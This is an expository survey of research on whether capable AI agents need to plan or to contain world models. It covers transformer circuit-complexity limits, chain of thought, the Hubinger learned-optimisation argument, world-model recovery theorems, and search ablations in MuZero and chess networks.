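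Tasks with simple rules sometimes require a complicated policy, but not always. Feng and Zhong construct one family of tasks whose rules a very shallow circuit can compute, but they build a hard logic puzzle into the task, which makes finding the best action as hard as any problem in *NP*, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In another family, the rules and the best policy are both simple, but calculating how much reward will follow is hard. An agent can act perfectly there with a simple fixed policy, while a planner that calculated exact values would do much more work to choose the same action.

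### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Most language models are *transformers*, networks that process all parts of their input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to do but doesn't add layers, so the network can't take any more steps in sequence. Theorists compare such a network to a *shallow circuit*, an arrangement of simple logic gates whose depth stays constant while the number of gates grows polynomially with the input's length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve when their gates include ones that take a majority vote.

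*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes tasks whose value function no constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. The proof shows that a circuit that computed it could also take a majority vote, which is impossible for circuits of this kind. A transformer can take a majority vote in a few layers, so the proof doesn't show that these tasks are beyond it.

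*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. Under standard assumptions, no such transformer can decide, for maps of every size, whether a route exists between two points along one-way streets. An agent that has to find its way would often face this problem.

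The limit changes if the transformer can write intermediate steps and read them back before it answers, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Each step it writes gives it another pass through all its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, $n$:

| Steps written before answering | What the transformer can solve |
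|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to $n$ | Also any task that needs only a fixed set of internal states, updated with each symbol read |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

The gains in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, and a slight change to the standard design. These results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. The limits are also conditional, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. They describe relating these formal results to real trained models as a central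 challenge for the field.

Polynomially many written steps would still not be enough for every Sokoban board, unless PSPACE problems are much easier than specialists believe. For easier problems, writing can give a network that is too shallow the extra steps it needs, but those steps may not amount to planning. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a list of operations to combine in order, much like instructions for rearranging five cards, with 60 possible final arrangements. Networks trained to write down the arrangement after each instruction solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When the experimenters erased what the networks had written, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. The task required the networks to keep track of a long sequence, but never to choose between alternatives.

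He and colleagues also prove that erasing the chain limits any transformer's average accuracy to what a shallow circuit can achieve, however the transformer was trained. This addresses the complaint that complexity theory is only about rare cases. For the card task, the limit is no better than guessing once the list is long enough, again on standard assumptions. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for ordinary mathematics problems. When He and colleagues erased the chains of openly available reasoning models on two sets of such problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. These models clearly depended on their chains, though a different model might have learned to solve some of the problems without one.

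### Why training might produce a planner

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may favour search, partly because training tends to prefer simple solutions and a search procedure can be much shorter than a description of all the behaviour it produces. They give the example of a maze. Listing the turns at 1,000 left-or-right junctions takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a general procedure for solving mazes takes 4,000 bits. The list is shorter for one such maze, but the procedure is shorter for five, or for a single maze with 5,000 junctions. A training process that strongly favoured short programs could therefore produce a general maze solver even if it had seen only one large maze.

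Hubinger and colleagues add an argument about variety. Think of optimisation as narrowing down a set of candidates, with one bit of optimisation cutting the set in half. Training can supply $P$ bits in total. If the environment has $N$ variants that each need a completely different policy, training has to divide its effort among them, whereas an agent that searches can direct all its own effort at the variant in front of it. If the agent supplies $x$ bits each time, and building an agent that can do so uses up $f(x)$ bits of training, then each variant receives

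$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

To see how this behaves, let $P$ be 10,000 and, purely for illustration, let $f(x)$ be $x^2$:

| Variants | Best amount of search ($x$) | Total bits per variant | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search makes little difference when there are ten variants, but when there are a thousand, training is best used to build a searcher that handles everything else.

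Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its main assumption favours their conclusion. It assumes that every variant needs a completely different policy, so nothing the agent learns about one can help with another. In Sokoban and most other tasks, habits work well because the variants have things in common. The model also puts no penalty on searching at the moment of decision, up to some maximum amount of search.

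### The cost of running a search

In 2022, critics disputed the compression argument on that last point, arguing that the usual measure of a program's simplicity is its length, which doesn't account for how long the program takes to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it happens to be in order, which takes 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Human programmers often accept slow code if it is short, because it takes them less time to write. *Gradient descent*, in contrast, trains a neural network by making many small changes to its parameters. The network's size and the amount of computation it does are fixed from the start, so gradient descent looks for the parameters that get the best results within those limits and saves nothing by making the program shorter.

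When a network has a fixed amount of computation, any it uses for search can't be used for something else. Suppose a network has 50 layers and explores a maze outward from the start, one square per layer. It can search no further than 50 squares. A network that has learned which kinds of corridor tend to be dead ends may do better with the same 50 layers. The critics concluded that gradient descent is more likely to produce a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, than a search with a simple objective.

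Hubinger and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They expected a penalty on running time to discourage learned optimisers, because training would then do more of the work in advance. They conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be an optimiser. They also thought many systems of the time would probably learn heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Gradient descent may also never reach a good search procedure if a partly formed one is useless, because it improves a network in small steps.

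One reply to the critics is that an agent can combine heuristics with search. It can use heuristics to pick out a few promising options and then compare only those, much as AlphaGo does. In the maze, a network could use learned heuristics about dead ends to choose two corridors to compare. This takes far less computation than exploring everything, and it could beat heuristics alone on an unfamiliar maze. The critics could accept this and still say that the heuristics account for most of the agent's success. The disagreement is then about how much search remains, and whether so little of it would bring the dangers people associate with planners.

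A second reply is that the amount of computation isn't always fixed. An agent with memory can carry intermediate results from one step to the next, and one that writes a chain of thought can go on for thousands of steps. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues expected such memory to favour learned optimisers. So the critics' argument applies best to a network that has to answer in a single pass, and becomes weaker as developers let agents do more computation before answering.

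Defenders of the compression argument also cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions even when nobody penalises complexity. This gives some reason to expect networks to generalise, but only a weak reason to expect them to do it by searching, because the evidence concerns how simple a network's behaviour is rather than how simple the mechanism behind it is. Simple behaviour can come from a messy collection of heuristics, and a short search program can behave in very complicated ways.

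Neither side's argument is conclusive, so learned optimisers are best treated as a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues presented them that way in 2019. They gave theoretical reasons instead of examples and expected learned optimisers mainly in more advanced systems. On their account, learned search should be more common in large networks with memory that train on varied tasks. It should be rarer when training rewards speed, when the tasks are narrow, or when developers have built a search procedure into the system, which reduces the benefit of learning one.

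### When planning is necessary after all

A big enough lookup table can always replace planning, but planning can be necessary for an agent with limited memory and computation that faces tasks new to it. A simple game shows how these conditions interact. Two players start with a string of symbols and alternate for ten turns in all. On each turn, the player adds A or B to the string, and a computer replaces the result with its *hash*, a scrambled code that is easy to calculate but has no known pattern. The player who goes first wins if the final code begins with a 1.

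If the game always starts from the same string, a player can play perfectly from a table of 1,023 positions, without planning. But when the game starts from a random 256-bit string, no table could hold all the possible games, and experience doesn't teach any rules of thumb because similar strings have unrelated codes. As far as anyone knows, perfect play then requires calculating where the moves lead and comparing the results, which can mean working through up to 1,024 possible games before the first move. A player without time for that will play little better than chance until the last few turns.

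Few tasks that people care about are as patternless as this. A new Sokoban board has a lot in common with old ones, and so does a new software bug or a new kitchen for a household robot. Habits can handle much of what is new in such tasks, and planning is needed only for the remainder. More memory or broader training can reduce that remainder, and a demand for near-perfect results can increase it. Researchers have to measure how large it is in a particular task and whether planning is worthwhile there, because neither can be derived from the existence of a perfect table or the difficulty of the hardest boards.

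## Does general competence require a model of the world?

An agent can't plan without some way of predicting what its actions will do, so one way to argue that capable agents must plan is to show first that they must have a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied in 1991 that they need one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his position as "the world is its own best model". On this view, all intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and acting in a continuous loop, and the agent never has to learn an explicit representation of its surroundings. For example, a robot can find out whether a door is open by looking at it.

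Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that does well enough on a varied set of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover that knowledge from the agent's choices alone. This counts against Brooks's view, though they accept that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported it.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that don't change. The agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state will be $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. Together, these *transition probabilities* describe how the environment works. In the theorem, a world model is any reasonably accurate estimate of them.

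The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. The goal is made of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. To do well, the robot has to choose the option that is more likely to work.

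The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to $n$, it must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem requires nothing else of the agent except that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its architecture and training don't matter.

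### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, and we want to find that number by watching an agent that already knows its way around the building. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first, and then the door must open *at most* $k$ times in ten pushes, or it can turn right first, and then the door must open *more than* $k$ times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its only decision is which way to turn first.

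We then repeat the question with different values of $k$:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The best possible agent switches from right to left at $k = 3$, so the door opens on roughly three pushes in ten. The estimate is less precise for a less competent agent. With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent still has to switch at 3, because switching earlier or later would hurt its performance too much. With $\delta = 0.5$, it could first choose left at 2, 3 or 4.

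We can ask the same kind of question about every transition in the environment and so build the whole model. More pushes give a finer estimate but also make the goal deeper. Ten pushes need a depth of 21, because the first turn takes one subgoal and each push takes two (one for getting to the door and pushing it, and one for the result).

Write $p$ for the true probability of a transition. Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate recovered in this way differs from $p$ by at most

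$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, a depth of 50 gives $\sqrt{0.5/(49 \times 0.9)}$, or about 0.11. Other values show what the bound depends on:

| True probability | Failure rate $\delta$ | Depth $n$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 200 | 0.16 |
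| 0.01 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.01 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have learned something about the environment if its goals are deep enough. But in the last row, the error of 0.01 is as large as the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that agents needn't learn rare transitions, which fits the idea that an imperfect agent can get by with a sparse model of what usually happens.

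### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

The theorem fails for *myopic* agents, which pursue only what happens right after their next action. Suppose one button turns on a light 90% of the time and another does so 80% of the time. An agent that wants the light on should press the first button, but it should do the same if the chances are 20% and 10%, and it loses nothing by doing so if they are equal. We can infer from its choice that the first button is at least as likely to work as the second, but not how likely either is to work.

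Richens and colleagues prove in general that even if we know what a perfect myopic agent would do for every immediate goal, any single transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. The door example escapes this limit because its goal involves repeated attempts, which let us vary a threshold, $k$, until the agent changes its choice. So the world-model theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals over several steps, and may not cover a machine built to do one job well.

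### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The recovery program used only the agents' choices. With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 for goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200. With 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, and deeper goals didn't reduce it further, presumably because the agents' own knowledge was no more accurate.

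Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method worked anyway, as long as the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for using the method on real agents, which are bound to fail at some goals.

The agents in the experiment, however, were model-based by design. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its actions. The recovery program found a model that the experimenters already knew was there, so the experiment doesn't show that model-free training produces a world model.

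### Agents that choose at random or cannot see everything

Real agents often choose partly at random, and they rarely see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, $\delta$ has to be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two alternatives gets at least half the best possible success rate, and an observer learns nothing about the door from its choices. Below that limit, the observer looks for the point at which the agent starts to favour the other alternative. The resulting bound is looser than the one for an agent that doesn't randomise. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 201, it allows an error of about 0.08 instead of 0.05.

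The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret because it applies even to an agent that gets the same observation in every state. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive but explains that the goals refer to the true states and there is no deadline, so after its first move the agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random. It will eventually reach the door and push it often enough, perhaps without ever noticing. Its only task is to judge at the start which alternative is more likely. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing useful could be perfect without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. We can therefore conclude little from the proof about what an agent has to know to find its way with limited information and time.

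Another result in the same paper needs much simpler goals. In the door example, a single goal covers all 1,024 possible sequences of ten openings and failures. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as "turn left and have the door open once, or turn right and have it fail $m$ times in a row". With our door, one opening has a probability of 0.30, three failures in a row 0.34, and four failures 0.24. A perfect agent therefore turns right when $m$ is 3 and left when $m$ is 4. These two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

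### When competence is uneven

Richens and colleagues note that if an agent's failure rate stays within a fixed limit below 1, the recovered model becomes as accurate as we like as the goals get deeper. But *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, whatever the limit, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal.

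Suppose, for example, that each extra subgoal multiplies the agent's success rate, relative to the best possible, by 0.99. The agent then succeeds 37% as often as the best agent after 100 subgoals, and less than 1% as often after 500. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the original theorem's bound on the model's error falls until a depth of about 100, where it is 0.12, and rises to 0.39 at a depth of 500. Testing this agent on still deeper goals would not guarantee a better model.

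Lu and colleagues respond by certifying one transition at a time instead of the whole environment. They use test goals for which the best possible success rate depends only on that transition, like the goals about the door. If the agent's choices are consistent with a low failure rate on those goals, its implied estimate for the transition must be accurate. However, the check requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, from a simulator or recorded data. An auditor can therefore use the method to test whether an agent has learned a known part of the world, but not to learn about a part the auditor doesn't already understand.

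Lu and colleagues also prove a limit on what we can learn from an agent's failures. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, we can always construct a different world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. For example, a robot that keeps trying a jammed door may believe that the door usually opens, or it may know that the door sticks but be bad at working out what follows. Its behaviour on those goals fits both explanations, so Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions they can't certify.

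One demonstration used a maze with 625 states, with a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door, but it often got stuck in loops when sent to write on the paper. As in the earlier experiment, the agent was built to plan, using a standard route-finding algorithm on a model it had estimated from experience. The demonstration shows that certification can identify the reliable parts of a model in an agent already known to use one.

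### What an agent has to remember

So far the agent has been in a single environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that could be in any of several environments and isn't told which. It proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that performs nearly optimally in both must have different memory contents in each when it reaches that state. This holds for any kind of memory, including the activity of a recurrent network.

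The ForkWorld test environment is a corridor ending in a fork. The agent's goal is to reach either the upper or the lower end, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. Any agent that picked an arm would succeed half the time. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because training pushed it toward contradictory actions at the fork and it often failed to commit to an arm before time ran out. An agent that saw its last few states and actions reached 88%, and recurrent networks reached 75% to 78%. A memoryless agent that was told whether the actions were swapped succeeded every time.

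A linear probe on the agents' internal activity detected the swap no better than chance on the first visit to the fork, since nothing in the corridor reveals it. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for agents with memory and still at chance for the agent without it.

Yamin and colleagues also prove that an observer can decode each action's local effects from the agent's memory, but only if the memory already holds enough information to predict how well the agent would do on a set of one-step test goals. They assume this condition rather than derive it from the agent's success. In ForkWorld, a decoder that predicted the next state at the fork from a recurrent network's memory was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always predicting the most common outcome.

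An agent could get these results with one remembered fact, whether the actions are swapped, and four rules for which action to take given that fact and the goal. Anyone who reads the remembered fact can predict where "up" will lead, but the agent never has to make that prediction. It can treat the fact as a cue, like the habit learners that pass the two-step task without planning.

### From having a model to using one

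These results all show that an observer can work out transition probabilities from an agent's choices or memory, but not that the agent consults those probabilities when it acts. Similarly, an astronomer could work out the moon's cycle from a printed tide table, but a sailor can use the same table to keep a boat off the rocks without working out that cycle.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to anything from a simulator to a video generator, and that even a policy can be seen as containing a model implicitly. Zhu also lists three uses for knowledge of the world: planning, simulated practice during training, and acting directly from a learned policy.

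A small example shows that the theorem can't establish planning by itself. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiment, has 2,000 possible transitions. For each transition, we work out the right first move for every threshold in a test with 25 attempts and store the results as 50,000 yes-or-no answers, which take up about 6 kilobytes. We add a table of 400 entries that gives the next step from each state towards each other state. An agent that only looks up its first move and its route, then repeats the tested action, will succeed at these goals as often as any agent could. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof requires competence only on a small set of goals like these, so it covers this agent, and an observer could recover an accurate world model from the agent's answers.

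Such a table wouldn't be enough for an agent that had to handle every goal. Cifuentes counts around $2^{2000}$ goals of depth 10 with just two alternatives in this environment. An agent with realistic memory would have to work out its answers from something much smaller, and the 2,000 transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to suspect that very general agents calculate with a model, but proving it would take two further premises.

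One premise is that an agent with limited memory can't be this competent unless it consults its model when it chooses. General rules might be enough, as they are for much of Sokoban. The other premise is that consulting the model means comparing courses of action, but the door example shows that it doesn't have to. An agent that has stored the number 0.3 can use its model by multiplying that number by ten and turning left whenever $k$ is at least 3, without simulating any pushes.

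None of these papers proves either premise. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Lu and colleagues discuss how planning could use certified transitions, but only by supposing that the agent plans with its internal representations. Yamin and colleagues show that decoded dynamics would be accurate enough to plan with, provided that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the predicted value of actions, but they don't show that the agent plans.

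Brooks may therefore still be partly right. An agent that can pursue many long goals in an environment of the kind Richens and colleagues describe must learn how that environment works, but it may not need to consult an explicit representation of it. To rule that out, a proof would have to take into account the agent's memory or computing time, because a large enough lookup table can match any level of success.

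## Which tasks reward planning at the moment of decision?

A large enough lookup table could match any planner, but real agents have limited memory and training, so only experiments can show how much worse they perform when they act without planning. In some tasks the difference is too small to detect, while in chess it can exceed 1,500 rating points.

### Escaping a predator

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulates a prey animal that crosses a grid to reach safety while a predator hunts it. One version of the prey plans before each step by simulating up to 5,000 states, trying out its own moves and the predator's likely replies, and takes the most promising move. The other version relies on habit. It picks from a set of complete routes that once brought the planner to safety, favouring those that have worked well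 before, and follows its chosen route to the end whatever the predator does.

On an open grid, prey that planned and prey that relied on habit survived about equally often, however far they could see. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the edge of the grid, so there was little to decide. Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles, in 200 random layouts. Habit again matched planning when there were few obstacles or very many, but with a moderate number the planner survived significantly more often. These layouts had open patches next to patches of cover, and several routes could work depending on where the predator went. The planner could hide behind an obstacle, or draw the predator to one side and escape on the other. When it could see only a few cells, it had to plan for all the places where the predator might be, and it lost its advantage.

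Fixed routes are a weak kind of habit, though. Suppose a wall has two gaps, the predator waits at one of them at random, and the prey can see which. A prey that always takes the left gap survives half the time. A planner always survives, but so does a prey with the rule "take the gap without the predator", which involves no simulation. A policy that reacts to each state might therefore have removed much of the advantage that Mugan and MacIver found for planning. They chose fixed routes because an agent that learned its habits by trial and error might have done worse just from too little practice. But their result mainly shows where responding to the predator helps, and doesn't establish how much of that response requires planning.

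### Search during training and search in use

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared planning with habits that react to each state. They studied DeepMind's MuZero, which runs a tree search inside its learned model. MuZero uses the search in three ways. During training, it searches to choose actions, which gives it better experience to learn from, and it trains its network to imitate the search results. After training, it still searches before every action.

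Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a small 9×9 board. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for full MuZero:

| Where the agent used a deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it learned from one-step predictions) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
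| To compute what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these, with no search after training | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and before every action after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from planning during training. An agent that had learned from searches could act without searching and keep about nine tenths of the full score. Searching while acting helped strongly in only two tasks, Go and Acrobot, the second of which requires the agent to swing a two-part pendulum upright.

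Sokoban surprisingly wasn't among the tasks that rewarded planning at the moment of decision, even though one wrong push can ruin a puzzle. Full MuZero solved 97% of its Sokoban puzzles, and its network had apparently learned in training most of what a search would have found. Even during training, looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable results in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that popular test environments demand less reasoning than they appear to. If so, the small gain from search reflects the choice of tasks as much as the value of planning.

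These results are also from 2020 and concern a single algorithm. More recently, *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) reports that in control tasks, sampling eight possible actions instead of one raised the average score by 14.1%. Choosing among 32 candidates took only 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 1.11 for taking the first. This is search without planning, because the candidates were single actions rather than sequences of actions. It shows that an agent can benefit from extra computation at the moment of decision without predicting what its actions will lead to.

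### Chess without search

Chess programs have traditionally relied heavily on search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without it. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the legal move it rates highest. It doesn't generate the position that a move leads to, so comparing the ratings isn't planning, though the network may have learned to look ahead internally.

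The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost exactly as many as AlphaZero did with search. It can't have solved them from memory, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data.

Its playing strength is harder to state. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points predicts about 64% of the points in a match and a lead of 400 about 91%. In fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that people resign lost games that a program would continue, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. The network also had help from Stockfish, which chose among its top five moves when all were near-certain wins, because the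 network rated many moves equally in easily won positions and could fail to finish the game. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the term "master", because nobody has tested such networks at the slower speeds of serious tournaments.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer network of this kind that is rated 2374, compared with 2299 for the 2024 network on the same scale, and uses less than a fiftieth as much computation per move. When it evaluates the position after every legal move, a minimal form of planning one step ahead, its rating rises to 2466.

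The most direct way to measure what planning adds is to run the same network with and without search. Ruoss and colleagues did this for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, did it for a small network that learned by playing itself, and *CHSM8* (2026) gives figures for a network called ChessLFM. The ratings come from different sets of opponents, so they can be compared only within each row.

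| Network and amount of search per move | Rating without search | Rating with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |
| Braun's network, 100 simulations | 1658 | 2456 | 798 |
| Braun's network, 100,000 simulations | 1658 | 3251 | 1,593 |
| ChessLFM, about 30 times the time per move | 1687 | 2001 | 314 |

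The gains from search are large but shrink as the search grows. The first 100 simulations added 798 points to the rating of Braun's network, while increasing the number from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137. Search remains essential for the strongest chess programs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela as of April 2026, and both programs use search.

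### Planning that happened before the game

One can object to calling this chess without planning, because the planning took place in advance. The network learned to predict estimates that Stockfish had found by searching, and its parameters now contain the results. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each of 15.3 billion moves, or about 8,864 days in total. The AlphaZero and Leela networks likewise learned from their own tree searches, and the Chessformer network learned from games in which an engine examined 600 positions per move.

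The objection is right about where the skill came from, since none of these networks shows that an agent could become so strong without planning somewhere in its training. But they do show that a deployed agent can play very well without running a search, which is often what matters for predicting how it will behave in use. The transfer of skill is also incomplete. In a tournament among the programs, the 270-million-parameter network rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish used to train it rated 2711. At that difference, Stockfish would be expected to score about 91% of the points against the network. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close this gap.

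Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why imitating a search may also be a poor way to learn to play without one. First, the network learns to predict how often the search examined each move, which is only a rough guide to the move most likely to win without search. Second, the training games were played with search, and a weaker player without it reaches a different range of positions.

To avoid both problems, Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong Leela network further by self-play, with no search at any stage. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on a large set of puzzles and from 77% to 81% on forced checkmates in four moves, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. These gains are small, and the network had already learned from millions of searches, so the experiment doesn't answer the objection.

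### How much search extra training can replace

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how computation in training trades off against search during play. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board, and then varied the number of positions each agent searched per move from 1 to 512. On a 9×9 board, an agent given ten times as much computation in training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much per move. This held until the agent was searching only one position.

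Jones had expected much less computation than this to be needed at test time. Jones concluded that the important difference is that a search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

Whether longer training or more computation at each move is more efficient depends on how often the agent will act, because the computation used in training is spread over all its moves. Suppose training took a million units of computation and each move takes 15. Training ten times as long uses another nine million units and reduces each move to 1, so it saves computation overall after about 643,000 moves.

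The rate at which training can replace search was measured in Hex, a small game with simple rules, and may differ in other tasks. *CHSM8* offers a rough comparison in chess. Two of its three networks, which make a single pass per move, were about 50 to 70 points ahead of ChessLFM with search in direct matches, although ChessLFM with search did better against Stockfish. A time limit complicates the choice further, because a smaller network takes less compute to run at each move, as *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) points out. Language models that reason in steps also gain from both more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but the Hex result does not establish the rate for them.

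### Conditions that favour planning

An agent should plan when the mistakes it would avoid cost more than the planning does. Let $h$ be the chance that its habit picks a bad action, $L$ the cost of a bad action, and $k$ the cost of the time that planning takes. Planning corrects a share $c$ of the habit's mistakes, but it also has a chance $e$ of replacing a good action with a bad one. Planning is then worthwhile if

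$$h\,c\,L > (1-h)\,e\,L + k$$

The baseline values are $h = 0.05$, $c = 0.8$, $e = 0.01$, $L = 100$ and $k = 1$. The other rows of the table change only what they list.

| Situation | Mistakes avoided | Cost of planning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.0 | 1.95 | Plan |
| Familiar situation ($h = 0.01$) | 0.8 | 1.99 | Habit |
| The goal has just changed ($h = 0.5$) | 40 | 1.5 | Plan |
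| Mistakes are easy to undo ($L = 10$) | 0.4 | 1.1 | Habit |
| Inaccurate model ($c = 0.5$, $e = 0.04$) | 2.5 | 4.8 | Habit |
| Little time to think ($k = 5$) | 4.0 | 5.95 | Habit |

Varied situations favour planning only if learned habits fail in them. Almost every chess game soon reaches a new position, but networks that play without search still choose good moves in most of these positions because the same patterns recur. In Mugan and MacIver's simulations of prey escaping a predator among a moderate number of obstacles, by contrast, knowing which route had worked before was little help in the next escape.

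Mistakes that an agent can't undo also add up over a long task. If a chess player blunders on 1% of moves, the chance of at least one blunder in 40 moves is 33%. If planning prevents four fifths of those blunders, the chance falls to 8%. This may be one reason search helps so much in chess, where a strong opponent can win after a single mistake. A single mistake can also lose a Sokoban level, but MuZero made so few there without search that search had little left to correct.

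A good habit can suddenly become a bad one when the goal changes, as in the two-room example. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because the rules and the goal stay the same. If a new rule counted stalemate as a win instead of a draw, an engine given that rule could find any stalemate within reach of its search, while a network without search would keep avoiding stalemates until someone retrained it. Similar reasoning applies to animals. In *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (2013), van Schaik, Damerius and Isler write that natural selection should favour planning where destinations change often and unpredictably and travel takes a lot of effort. They think most animals manage well with innate rules and learned associations. They found that the direction in which a male orangutan calls near his nest in the evening predicts, better than chance, where he will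 travel for most of the next day. He seems to settle on a direction in advance, though this doesn't show that he compares alternatives.

Planning time grows quickly as an agent looks further ahead, as the forks in the first section showed, but an agent can save time by planning only where it helps. Mugan and MacIver built a prey agent that followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when it entered areas with many ways in and out. Its survival rate was not significantly different from that of a prey agent that planned at every step.

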